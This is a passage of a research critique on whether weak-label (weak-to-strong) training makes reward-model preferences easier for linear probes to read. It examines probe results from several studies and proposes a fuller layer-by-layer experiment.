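Measuring readability before and after weak-label training would be more direct than measuring drift, since a representation can change a lot without becoming harder to read. Le and colleagues fitted probes to their trained Llama students using correct HelpSteer3 labels. The probes scored 71.1% on the ordinary student and 75.2% on the anchored one. Scores were also higher for the anchored student on Anthropic Helpful, by 4.9 points, and on UltraFeedback, by 0.9. They report no probe on the untrained student, so these results can't show whether weak labels made preferences easier or harder to read.

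The probes may also have been poor. The ordinary student's own reward head scored 75.7% on HelpSteer3, even though it was trained on weak labels. A probe trained on correct labels should have done at least as well if it used the same activations. In OpenAI's experiments, the probe did beat the student's own answers.

*Explanation, Debate, Align* (Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama, 2024) reports that probes for every concept tested were more accurate after weak-to-strong training than before. The paper is not reliable evidence, because it describes replacing the output layer of GPT-4 models through OpenAI's public API, which doesn't permit this. It also gives the probe results only as a chart, without saying which layers or how many labels the probes used. Many of its other findings closely match those that OpenAI had already published.

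The main evidence that weak labels make the target more readable is OpenAI's six-point rise, which was measured only at the last layer. Fine-tuning can also make a misleading feature more readable, as Mendelson and Belinkov found for word overlap in BERT. A better experiment would probe every layer for both the target and the feature that misleads the supervisor, and test the probes on a second dataset. It would also compare the pretrained student with one copy trained on weak labels and another trained on correct labels, because only the difference between the two copies can be due to the supervisor's errors.
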